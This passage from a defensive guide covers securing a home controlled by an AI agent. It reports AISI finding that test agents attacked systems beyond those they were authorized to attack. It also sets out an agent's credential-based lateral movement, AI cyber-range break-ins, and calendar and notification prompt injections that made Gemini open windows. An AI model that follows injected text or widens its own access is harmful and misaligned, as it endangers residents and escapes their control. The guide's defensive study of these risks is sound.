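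The reporter did not see Azdoufal drive a stranger's vacuum or watch through its camera, which DJI had already blocked by the time of the demonstration. Azdoufal says this worked earlier and that he tested it with a friend. DJI admitted a fault in how its servers checked permissions and said it created a "theoretical potential" for unauthorized access to live video. The company also said that actual cases were extremely rare and almost all came from researchers testing their own devices. The evidence for access to status data from thousands of strangers' vacuums is strong, but the claim that he could have watched thousands of homes rests mainly on his own account and DJI's partial admission.

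The vacuums communicate through MQTT, a protocol in which devices send messages to a central server under named topics and programs subscribe to the topics they want. Business Standard's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access* (2026) explains that each user should have access only to their own device's topics. DJI's server verified that Azdoufal's token was valid but didn't properly restrict which topics he could subscribe to, which in OAuth terms is a failure of authorization rather than authentication.

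Encryption didn't help, because Azdoufal was inside the connection with a valid login. DJI stressed that the connection between vacuum and server had always been encrypted, and Azdoufal replied that this protects messages only from people outside the connection. A token that expired every ten minutes or was tied to his key wouldn't have helped either, since he was its rightful holder.

DJI says it found the fault itself in late January, which Azdoufal doubts. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the company released fixes on February 8 and 10. The first hadn't reached all of its servers, so the demonstration still worked after DJI had told The Verge that the issue was resolved. In *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI says it found no evidence that anyone misused user data and lists three security certifications for the Romo. If the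 vacuum already had them while the fault existed, such certifications don't prove to residents that a maker's servers check every request.

Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that the person approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E gives everything those checks actually allow, α translates the result into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The formula requires that the person approved everything the system allows. For the vacuum, the approved policy covered one device, but the servers allowed access to about 7,000.

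The example grant can also fail if the upper temperature limit is lost when the token is issued. Suppose the resident approves the structured request with its limit, but the authorization server issues a token containing only "thermostat:set". The hub verifies the token correctly and accepts 30 °C because the token doesn't include the limit.

The resident can test for this by having the agent request 22 °C and confirming that the hub refuses. That test wouldn't have revealed DJI's fault, which appeared only when someone used one customer's token to reach another customer's device. Two neighbors with the same product could check for that fault by agreeing to try one's token on the other's device.

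## Reaching other machines on the local network

Limits on what the agent may ask of the hub don't stop the laptop from connecting directly to the camera or the storage box. Whether the agent can get into either depends partly on the laptop's operating system and partly on which passwords and keys the agent can find.

### Local network access as a permission

Apple's operating systems show an alert asking the user for permission the first time a program tries to use the local network, and they apply the answer from then on, according to *TN3179*, an Apple technical note for developers. Connecting to a device, searching for devices and looking up a name that ends in ".local" all trigger the alert. iPhones have required this permission since iOS 14 and Macs since macOS 15.

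The alert names an app. If the agent's app starts a helper program, such as a local MCP server, macOS tries to trace the helper's connection back to the app and records the resident's answer once for both. The resident therefore can't allow the helper that contacts the hub while refusing another helper of the same app.

On a Mac, command-line tools that the user runs from Terminal, and any programs those tools start, get access without an alert. An agent that the resident starts from Terminal can therefore connect to the camera without her permission. Apple also exempts traffic from Safari, so an agent that controls Safari could open the router's settings page even if she had denied local network access to the agent's own app.

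Apple counts an address as local only if the Mac reaches it directly over a network such as Wi-Fi or Ethernet. This excludes VPNs and any address that the router has to forward traffic to. If the resident moves the camera to a separate network and the router still forwards connections to it, the camera no longer counts as local, so an app can contact it without triggering the alert.

An iPhone app without local network permission may still be able to control the home. Apple's *If an app would like to connect to devices* explains that such an app can use system services such as HomeKit, which has its own permission. If an agent works only through Apple Home, the resident can probably refuse it local network access without losing anything.

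Until recently, any Android app with permission to use the internet could also reach devices on the local network. According to Android Developers' *Local network permission*, an app built for Android 17 has no local access until the user grants it, while apps built for earlier versions keep their access until their developers update them. Android groups the new permission with others for nearby devices, such as Bluetooth, so an app that already has one of those gets local network access without another prompt.

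Android also has a narrower option, in which the system searches for devices and shows the user a list, and the app can connect only to the device the user picks. This would suit the example grant well, because an agent's app could get access to the hub and nothing else. But Android's documentation cites home automation as an example of software that needs the broad permission, so developers of home agents will probably request that one.

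Chrome's prompt appears when a public website tries to connect to a local address, and the permission belongs to that website. According to Chrome for Developers (2025), the prompt is meant to stop sites from sending forged requests to routers and other devices, and to make it harder for sites to identify people by what is on their network. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives the wording from Chrome 142 as "Look for and connect to any device on your local network."

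Chrome's prompt for local network access applies to websites, so it doesn't cover an agent program on the laptop. It may not stop an agent that controls Chrome either. WICG's *Local Network Access*, the draft standard behind the prompt, notes that Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, checks pages embedded in a site but not whole pages opened in a tab. The agent could therefore open the router's page in a new tab without triggering the prompt.

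### Why one answer covers every device

Apple's alert, Android's broad permission and Chrome's prompt all grant access to the whole local network. The software checks whether an address is local, which doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a thermostat or a network storage drive. A home app also has to find new devices, which it does by sending messages to the whole network.

WICG's draft lets browsers limit a website to particular devices, but Chrome's prompt covers any device. Chrome's developers had earlier tried requiring each device to approve connections from public websites, but they had difficulty rolling this out. Device makers would have had to add support, and many older devices would probably never have received the update.

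A permission for the whole network can also carry over to other networks. If the resident allows a website to use her home network and then takes the laptop to her parents' house, the website keeps its permission there. The address her printer had at home may belong to her parents' camera. WICG suggests tying each permission to an identifier for the network, but its draft doesn't require this.

Android's device list shows that giving an app permission for a single device is practical when the operating system searches for devices. The permission only lets the app connect, so the device has to control what the app may do after that.

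### Devices and servers that trust local callers

Chen, Vanderlinden and Vanhoef (2025) found that a malicious Android app with only the internet permission could collect private data from devices that trust the local network. By manipulating how devices find one another, the app could also place itself between them and intercept their traffic. They also found ways around existing defenses. Their study predates the Android 17 permission and doesn't measure how often apps carry out such attacks.

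MCP servers can have the same weakness. The US National Security Agency reports in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that many implementations of the protocol omit authentication entirely. Like Hass-MCP in its network mode, a server without authentication carries out commands for any machine that can connect to it, including a compromised camera. On a Mac, Apple's alert wouldn't warn the resident about such a server, because waiting for incoming connections doesn't trigger the alert.

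Limiting the server to connections from its own machine blocks connections from the camera, but the agent can still connect if the server runs on the laptop. WICG notes that software on a user's own device already has the most privileged position on the network.

The agent program can itself be the open server. OpenClaw, one of the agents Google names for its Home MCP service, can run on a resident's own computer. If she left its controls open to the network without requiring a login, anyone who connected could direct the agent and use whatever access it has.

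A malicious website may also be able to use DNS rebinding to contact a device that trusts local callers. The site's domain name first resolves to its own server and later to an address inside the home. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser may treat the device as part of the site and let the site read the device's replies. WICG's draft therefore requires browsers to check the actual address of each new connection.

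van Ieperen (2026), in *Local Network Access Standard*, found that permission prompts work well against traditional DNS rebinding but offer less protection against coordinated adversaries. The prompts also depend on the resident's answer. If the device requires a credential, it has some protection even when she taps Allow by mistake. But the credential has to be a good one, and MDN's *Local network access* points out that many people never change the default passwords on their devices.

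### Credentials that open a whole machine

A password on the storage box doesn't keep the agent out if the laptop has saved that password. Most laptops accumulate saved credentials over the years, and the resident may have forgotten some of them.

SSH, a protocol for running commands on another computer, often uses a private key stored in a file. If the resident once created a key to maintain the storage box, a program that can use that key can log in as her. It can then do anything her account allows, unless the box's administrator has restricted the key to a single command.

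Anyone with the router's password controls the network and may be able to remove the barrier between the laptop and the camera. The storage box's password gives access to its files, some of which may contain other credentials.

A private VPN connects computers in different places as if they shared a network. If the laptop has joined one, programs on it may be able to reach a computer at the resident's office or her parents' house. These programs often don't need a credential to use the connection, because the laptop is already connected. Apple's local network alert doesn't cover this traffic.

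None of these credentials has the limits of the example grant. The resident never gave them to the agent, but if it runs under her user account, it can probably read many of the files she can. A credential broker would keep the hub's token away from the agent, but it wouldn't protect the other passwords on the laptop.

### Calculating effective reach

Lateral movement means going from one machine to others with access or credentials found along the way. To see how far an agent could move this way, the resident can calculate the agent's effective reach, which is everything it could get into with the credentials it finds.

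Machines alone are too coarse for this calculation. The agent already has limited access to the hub, for example, and full control of the hub would be very different. Each item in the calculation is therefore a machine with a particular level of access. The calculation goes as follows:

- R(0) is the laptop, with the access the agent has there.
- K(i) is every credential the agent can read or use from the items in R(i).
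- R(i+1) is R(i), plus everything that R(i) can connect to and that either accepts a credential in K(i) or doesn't require one.

The resident repeats the last two steps until R(i+1) = R(i). The final set is the agent's effective reach. The process always ends because the set never shrinks and a home has a limited number of machines and access levels.

Suppose the agent runs under the resident's account on the laptop, where it can open her files and run commands. The laptop has saved passwords for the camera and the storage box. The hub backs itself up to the storage box every night, and the backup contains an administrator token that the hub still accepts, perhaps a long-lived one like those Home Assistant issues.

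| Round | New access | What allows it | Credentials found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Laptop | The agent runs there | Limited hub token; passwords for the camera and storage box |
| 1 | Hub, within the example grant; camera; storage box | Credentials on the laptop | Administrator token in the hub's backup |
| 2 | Hub, as administrator | Token from the backup | The hub's authority over its devices |
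| 3 | Lock, lights and thermostat, without the grant's limits | The hub's authority | None |

Another round adds nothing. The example grant lets the agent read whether the door is locked, but the agent's effective reach includes unlocking it. This happens because the storage box contains a credential more powerful than the one needed to open the box. No single credential on the laptop opens the lock, and every system in the table checks credentials correctly.

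The calculation doesn't predict what the agent will do. The agent may run for 30 days without opening the backup. But if its own token stopped working, an agent that kept trying to finish its task might look for another. Text planted in something the agent reads could also lead it to search for one.

The result can also be too small, because the calculation leaves out software flaws that allow entry without a credential. A cautious resident can account for these flaws by counting any device that no longer receives security updates as one that doesn't require a credential.

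### Recalculating after two changes

The resident could begin with the token in the backup. She should revoke it on the hub rather than just delete it from the latest backup, because older backups probably contain it too. Revoking it makes all the copies useless. If she later restores the hub from an old backup, the token may start working again, so she should then check the hub's list of tokens.

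With the token revoked, the calculation ends after round 1. The agent can no longer unlock the door, but it can still view the camera and open the family's photographs.

She could instead put the laptop on a separate network and set the router to let it connect only to the hub and the internet. In round 1, the agent then gets only its limited access to the hub. The saved passwords for the camera and the storage box are still on the laptop, but the agent can't connect to either device.

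This works only if the agent can't leave the separate network. The laptop has probably saved the main network's Wi-Fi password, so an agent that can change the laptop's settings could rejoin the main network. The resident should delete both that password and the router's password from the laptop. A VPN that includes both the laptop and the storage box could also bypass the separation.

If the resident once downloaded a backup to the laptop and left it there, the agent has the administrator token from the start. The separate network still lets the agent connect to the hub, so it could unlock the door.

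| Change | Camera and storage box | Unlocking the door |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within reach | Within reach |
| Token revoked | Within reach | Out of reach |
| Network separated | Out of reach | Out of reach, unless the laptop has a copy of the token |
| Both | Out of reach | Out of reach |

With both changes, the agent's access outside the laptop is limited to what the resident approved, if the hub enforces the example grant and has no flaw that lets the agent bypass it.

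She should repeat the calculation when she adds a device, when she saves a new password, and when an MCP server changes. According to the NSA, an approved server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without being approved again. An update could therefore extend the agent's reach without any action by the resident.

### Results from simulated networks

The better an agent is at finding and exploiting software flaws, the more machines it could reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In one range, The Last Ones, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person around 20 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security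 Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed this range in three of ten attempts in April 2026. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Mythos Preview had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 1, 2026) describes it as a company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the fictional company's research division.

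Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

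These results don't measure how likely it is that an agent could take over a home. Zero Energy was a network of Windows computers with centrally managed accounts, so success there is weak evidence that an agent could break into a particular camera or lock. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against cyberattacks and instructed the models to break in. An agent that controls a home's heating normally has its safeguards on and a harmless task.

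Some differences make a home easier to attack. A mistake in the range's configuration gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but they still had no login credentials. An agent on the resident's laptop also starts inside the network, but it may have several passwords. Like most homes, Zero Energy had no security staff to respond to an attack, but its computers ran automated protection software, which a camera or lock is unlikely to have. Home devices may also be years behind on updates, while the range's computers were only a few months behind.

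*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the model-testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the two evaluators probably use the word for different levels of protection.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK company networks by themselves. He expected freely downloadable models to have similar abilities during 2027. He also cautioned that AISI's results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. Residents who run downloadable models on their own hardware may not have the safeguards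 that come with a hosted service.

In 2026, AISI also reported that agents in a controlled test had gone beyond the systems they were authorized to attack. A resident therefore shouldn't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent away from the storage box.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a program, such as which files it can open and which addresses it can contact. The NSA recommends running tools in a sandbox to block lateral movement, in which an attacker uses one compromised machine to reach others. It also advises explicitly denying an MCP server access to any files or internal networks it doesn't need.

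In the example home, a sandbox could let the agent read only its own folder and connect only to the hub and the model's provider. This would remove the saved passwords from the first row of the calculation, and the camera and the storage box from the second. A sandbox is probably the best single protection for this home, because it limits both the credentials the agent can find and the machines it can contact. It also lets the resident keep using the same laptop for her photographs.

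But the sandbox has to cover the agent program and everything it starts. If it covers only the commands the agent runs, a separate file-reading tool might still open the saved passwords. The NSA names several systems that can enforce these limits, including AppContainers on Windows and AppArmor on Linux. Configuring them takes some skill, so most residents will depend on the agent's developer to do it.

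A resident who doesn't trust the developer's sandbox could run the agent on a cheap second computer or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside the laptop. Either would keep her saved passwords away from the agent unless she copies them there. But a virtual machine can usually connect to the local network, so its connections need limits too.

### Separate networks and outbound filtering

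A separate network doesn't depend on the agent's developer or the laptop's operating system, but it is less convenient. The laptop could no longer save its backups to the storage box, and searches for devices usually don't cross between networks. Many guest networks also block all access to the main network, so the agent would have to reach the hub through the internet. A second computer for the agent would avoid some of this trouble, because the laptop could stay on the main network.

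The agent can also pass information between networks that the router keeps apart. The NSA notes that MCP servers with no direct connection to each other can still receive information through a client they share. If the resident gives the agent access to both the hub and a cloud copy of the family's files, the agent could copy text from the files into a request to the hub, even though the router blocks all traffic between the laptop and the storage box. When she works out what the agent can reach, she should include every server it connects to.

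Outbound filtering limits where a program can send data. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy, a program that forwards requests only to approved addresses. The heating agent could work with a very short list, perhaps only its model provider. An agent that searches the web would need a much longer one, and each added address is another place where it could send the family's data.

A filter on internet traffic also doesn't stop the laptop from connecting to the camera, because that traffic never leaves the home. It doesn't protect data from the model's provider either, because the provider has to receive whatever the model reads. Filtering is still worthwhile if the agent can access private files, but a resident whose main concern is the lock should start with the sandbox and the token.

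### Applying the NSA's advice at home

The NSA wrote its guidance for organizations, and some of it assumes staff that a household doesn't have. For example, it recommends sending records of tool calls to a central monitoring system, where a security team can look for suspicious patterns. A resident can keep the same records and read them after something goes wrong, but she is unlikely to notice an intrusion while it happens.

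The guidance also predates the July 2026 version of MCP, so its warnings about stolen session identifiers apply mainly to older servers. The warning about missing authentication still applies.

The NSA also advises organizations to scan their networks regularly for MCP servers that accept calls without a login. A resident can check the server she uses more simply by removing the token from the agent program's settings, restarting the program and asking for the temperature. If the server still returns a new reading, it accepts calls without a token, and other machines on the network may be able to use it too.

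The NSA prefers local MCP servers to remote ones for private data because they reduce the risk of a leak. In a home, however, a local server also adds a credential and a service to a network that nobody monitors. The advice makes sense if the server requires authentication and runs in a sandbox. Otherwise, a resident who avoids the risk of relying on one company may expose herself to risk from every device on her Wi-Fi.

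The NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy results, which Help Net Security summarizes, is also for organizations, but its recommendations on updates and backups suit a household. The resident should install updates promptly and replace a camera that no longer gets them. She should also keep a tested backup where the agent can't reach it, such as on a disk that she unplugs after each backup. The storage box may hold the only copies of the family's photographs, and an agent with its password may be able to delete them.

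## Hidden instructions that misuse a granted permission

Suppose the agent runs in a sandbox on a separate network, with a token that covers only the example grant. It also reads the family's calendar to know when to heat the house. A stranger sends an invitation whose title contains instructions for the agent, and the model follows them. The agent sets the heating to 21 °C and leaves it there while the family is away for a week.

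The hub accepts the request because the token is genuine and covers the thermostat, and 21 °C is within the permitted range. Authentication and authorization establish whether the agent may make a request, but not why the model made it.

Hidden instructions that reach the model through material the agent reads are called indirect prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model. Indirect injection is the greater concern in a home because the attacker needs no access to the agent.

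### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a mistake at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file of its own, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file in that file's directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and named it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

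The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it. Hardy traces the mistake to the fact that it had no way to express which authority it meant to use for which file. A home agent has a similar problem:

| Tymshare | Example home |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The operators who gave it permission | The resident |
| Permission to write in the directory | The token for the hub |
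| The customer who named the billing file | The stranger who sent the invitation |
| The file name | The text in the invitation |
| The operating system | The hub |
| The billing records | The thermostat |

In one respect, the agent is in a worse position than the compiler, whose customer could supply only a file name and whose code determined what happened to that file. An invitation can contain any text, and the model receives it in the same context as the resident's request. Nothing in that context reliably separates her instructions from the stranger's.

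Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a customer without access to the bills could not give the compiler a capability for them. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents.

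In the example home, capabilities would keep the agent away from devices for which it has none, but it needs one for the thermostat, and hidden instructions can lead the model to misuse it. The code of Hardy's compiler would make it always use the customer's capability for debugging output, whereas a model decides each time how to use its capabilities, unless software outside the model keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data.

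### Calendar invitations that opened windows

In early 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated such attacks on Google's Gemini assistant (*Invitation Is All You Need!*, 2025). They tested its web and phone apps and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

In the home attacks, the researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, the title entered the conversation. When the user then sent an ordinary reply, such as a thank-you, Gemini operated a device through Google Home. The researchers used this method to open an apartment's windows, switch on its boiler and turn on its lights.

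Google had tried to prevent one part of the assistant from triggering another. The calendar component kept its context private, and only a central model could start the Google Home component. But the calendar component passed its output, which included the attacker's text, to the central model. The central model then called Google Home with the access the user had given it.

The paper rates four of its 14 scenarios as "critical": opening the windows, streaming video of the user through Zoom, stealing emails, and a worm that spreads by email. Phishing and the theft of meeting details are "very high". Switching on the boiler, turning on the lights, locating the user and making the assistant speak abusively are "high". Spam, changes to the calendar and an unwanted download are "medium", and disinformation stored in the assistant's memory is "low".

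The researchers did not carry out all 14 themselves. They took the disinformation scenario from someone else's earlier work, and they described phishing and the worm as extensions of attacks they had performed. They reported that 73% of the threats were high to critical, but only 10 of the 14 on their own list, or 71%, have those ratings. Google Home's tools also covered locks and thermostats, but the researchers demonstrated no attacks on either.

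Each rating combines the impact of an attack with its likelihood, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. For the home attacks, the scores were:

- 3 for equipment, because a laptop is enough
- 2 for expertise, at the level of a computing graduate
- 3 for opportunity, because the attacker can choose any time
- 2 for knowledge, because the attacker needs the victim's email address
- 3 for preparation, which takes less than a day
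- 2 for user interaction, because the user only has to do something routine

The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". The term therefore means the attack is easy to attempt and is not a measured success rate.

The invitation also has to get into the calendar. Google lets users choose whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Nassi and colleagues expected most people to keep the default. They also pointed out that the attacker could be a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whose invitation would appear even under the known-senders setting. A former partner may also know which devices the home has.

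The researchers reported the attacks to Google on February 22, 2025. In a statement that June, Google said its three main defenses were requiring more confirmations for sensitive actions such as controlling devices, handling links more strictly, and using classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google had rerun the original attacks with many variations, but it published no success rates. It also called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them.

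### Phone notifications after Google's fixes

Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain with their proposed defenses in place. They assumed an attacker would then need specialist AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. The likelihood score falls to 1.17, which lowers the risk rating to "medium" for the windows and "low" for the boiler and lights. But the boundary for "unlikely" is 1.2, so one more point on any factor that isn't already at its maximum would raise the windows to "high".

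Or Yair, one of the three researchers, soon got past the defenses Google had deployed. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how he used phone notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. The earlier method failed every time he tried to operate a device with it, but Gemini would still open a window if it had asked the user and the user had said yes. Yair found a way to add that question to the conversation unnoticed while the user answered a harmless one. Google's check apparently treated the "yes" as an answer to the hidden question.

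He could again control windows, a boiler and lights. He could also store false information in Gemini's long-term memory and schedule recurring actions, which the calendar attacks had not achieved. A confirmation offers little protection if the attacker can influence the conversation in which it takes place.

Yair reported this on August 17, 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. Google confirmed on November 14 that an improved classifier had mitigated the attacks. Google's defenses differed from those in the earlier paper, so Yair's success doesn't disprove that estimate, but it suggests that researchers and companies can easily overestimate how much work a new attack will take. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside the research.

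Public demonstrations of these attacks on Amazon's Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, Google's assistant for smart speakers, are harder to find. Those products may have better defenses, or researchers may have studied them less. SafeBreach warns that Gemini's memory applies to the user's whole account, so false information planted through a phone could affect a smart speaker, but it does not describe testing this on a speaker.

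An outside agent connected through Home MCP could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if it also reads the resident's messages. Google's block on unlocking would still protect the door, but press reports of the block don't mention motorized windows.

### Where outside text enters a home agent

An attacker needs a place to put text where the agent will read it.

| Channel | Who can put text there | Evidence |
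|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Demonstrated, with control of home devices |
| Phone notifications | Anyone who can message the resident | Demonstrated, with control of home devices |
| Email | Anyone with the address | Demonstrated on Gemini, for video streaming and theft of email details |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its visitors | Demonstrated on agents that use browsers |
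| Camera captions | Anyone who can show text to the camera | Plausible |
| Device names | Anyone who can add or rename a device | Plausible |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | Plausible |

The two Gemini studies did not test the last three channels. "Plausible" means that the attack follows from how agents work, and other researchers may already have demonstrated it.

Camera captions have the most supporting evidence of the three. Nassi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which instructions hidden in images and sounds misled models that accept such input. If a model writes captions for a doorbell camera, a visitor could hold up a sign, and the caption might include the sign's text and pass it to the agent. *PromptShield Home* (2026) proposes a defense for smart-home agents against injection through their surroundings.

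Device names and tool descriptions reach the model during normal use. When the agent lists the home's devices, it receives names that people chose. The operator of an MCP server can change the server's tool descriptions after the resident has connected the agent to it.

The heating agent needs very few of these channels. The occupancy sensor returns a value, which has no room for a paragraph of instructions. The resident could tell the agent the family's usual hours instead of connecting the calendar, and the sensor would still show when everyone was away. The remaining channels would mainly be device names and tool descriptions, which are harder for a stranger to change. Nassi and colleagues similarly advise users to turn off any part of an assistant they don't need.

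### How often attacks succeed

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, built a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks with the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that a single attempt against that model succeeded 0.2% of the time, and that an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

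Anthropic produced these figures about its own product and a competitor's. It tested Claude without additional safeguards but tested the competing models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards, so the conditions did not obviously favor Claude.

Gray Swan launched its own public tracker in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with 2.3% and 2.5% compromised within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, while Nvidia's freely downloadable Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests and controls the conclusions, though it has developed other tests with Nvidia.

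Downloadable models generally did worse than closed ones. A resident who runs a model on her own Home Assistant hub keeps more of her data at home, but the model may be much easier to mislead.

Developers' headline figures can hide the difference between direct and indirect attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The second figure is more relevant to an agent that reads mail, and it means nearly 3 in 100 attacks succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

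Anthropic acknowledges that a fixed set of attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, so it uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through practice. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With safeguards that inspect the results of tool calls, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, across four scenarios.

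Anthropic's browser test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Opus 5 failed in 3.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents this as a possible breakthrough. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, zero failures in 129 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

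Attackers also choose situations deliberately. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test in which no attack on Anthropic's coding agent succeeded. A researcher then made a small number of targeted attempts, and roughly 60 to 80% of them succeeded. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, but PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in such findings.

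None of these tests measured attacks on a home's heating. The Gray Swan scenarios involve irreversible harm, such as deleting data or sending money. A request to set the heating to 21 °C looks harmless, so a model might follow it more readily. The published rates could therefore be too low for this agent.

### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

If each attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If n attacks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

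1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%. Older Claude models show larger gaps over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat gives those for Opus 4.6 without safeguards.

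| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row. One likely reason is that an average rate combines easy and difficult situations. Suppose the model can't be misled in half of all situations, and each attack succeeds 9.4% of the time in the other half. The average is 4.7%, but even 100 attempts can succeed in at most half of the situations.

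The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each failure, which would make p rise as n grows.

In the example home, n counts only the times the model reads an attack, not the harmless text that makes up most of its reading. If one malicious invitation stays in the calendar and the agent reads it once a day for the 30 days of the grant, the formula gives a risk of 5.8% with p = 0.2% and 61% with p = 3.1%. But the agent reads the same text each time, so a model that ignored it on the first day will probably ignore it on the second. If the outcome were the same every day, the risk for the whole month would stay at 0.2% or 3.1%.

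The expected number of successful attacks across many homes is simpler to calculate, because the outcomes don't have to be independent. If 100,000 agents each read one attack and each has a 0.2% chance of being misled, the expected number of misled agents is 200. An attacker can raise that number with almost no extra effort by sending the same invitation to more people. The actual number could be far from 200, because homes that use the same model may all resist or all be misled by a particular text.

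### The harm from one success

The example grant limits what the agent can do if the model follows hidden instructions, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow them. The comparison below assumes that the hub enforces the grant and that the agent can't reach other machines on the network.

| Attacker's aim | Example grant | Whole-home access |
|---|---|---|
| Waste energy or make the home uncomfortable | Any setting from 16 to 21 °C | Any setting the thermostat accepts, plus other appliances |
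| Get into the home | The hub refuses to unlock the door | Open the windows, and unlock the door if the platform allows it |
| Watch the family | Occupancy and the state of the lock | Cameras and past events too |
| Keep control | Access ends after 30 days | Access may last until someone removes it, and new automations may continue afterwards |

The two read permissions in the example grant are probably more dangerous than the thermostat permission. A burglar could use them to learn when the house is empty and whether the front door is locked. Heating an empty house to 21 °C for a week wastes some money, and 16 °C on a winter night is unpleasant, though it could harm someone frail.

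To send that information out, the agent needs a channel the attacker can observe. In the calendar study, the researchers extracted meeting titles by making the phone's browser open a web address that contained them. A heating agent that can't browse or send messages is much less useful for leaking information. The resident could also ask whether the agent needs to read the lock, since the occupancy sensor already shows when to turn the heating down.

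On the scale that Nassi and colleagues used, misusing the thermostat would probably rate about the same as switching on the boiler, which is "high" when attacks are very likely and "low" when they are unlikely. Opening the windows is "critical" when attacks are very likely and still "medium" when they are unlikely.

### Whether better models will be enough

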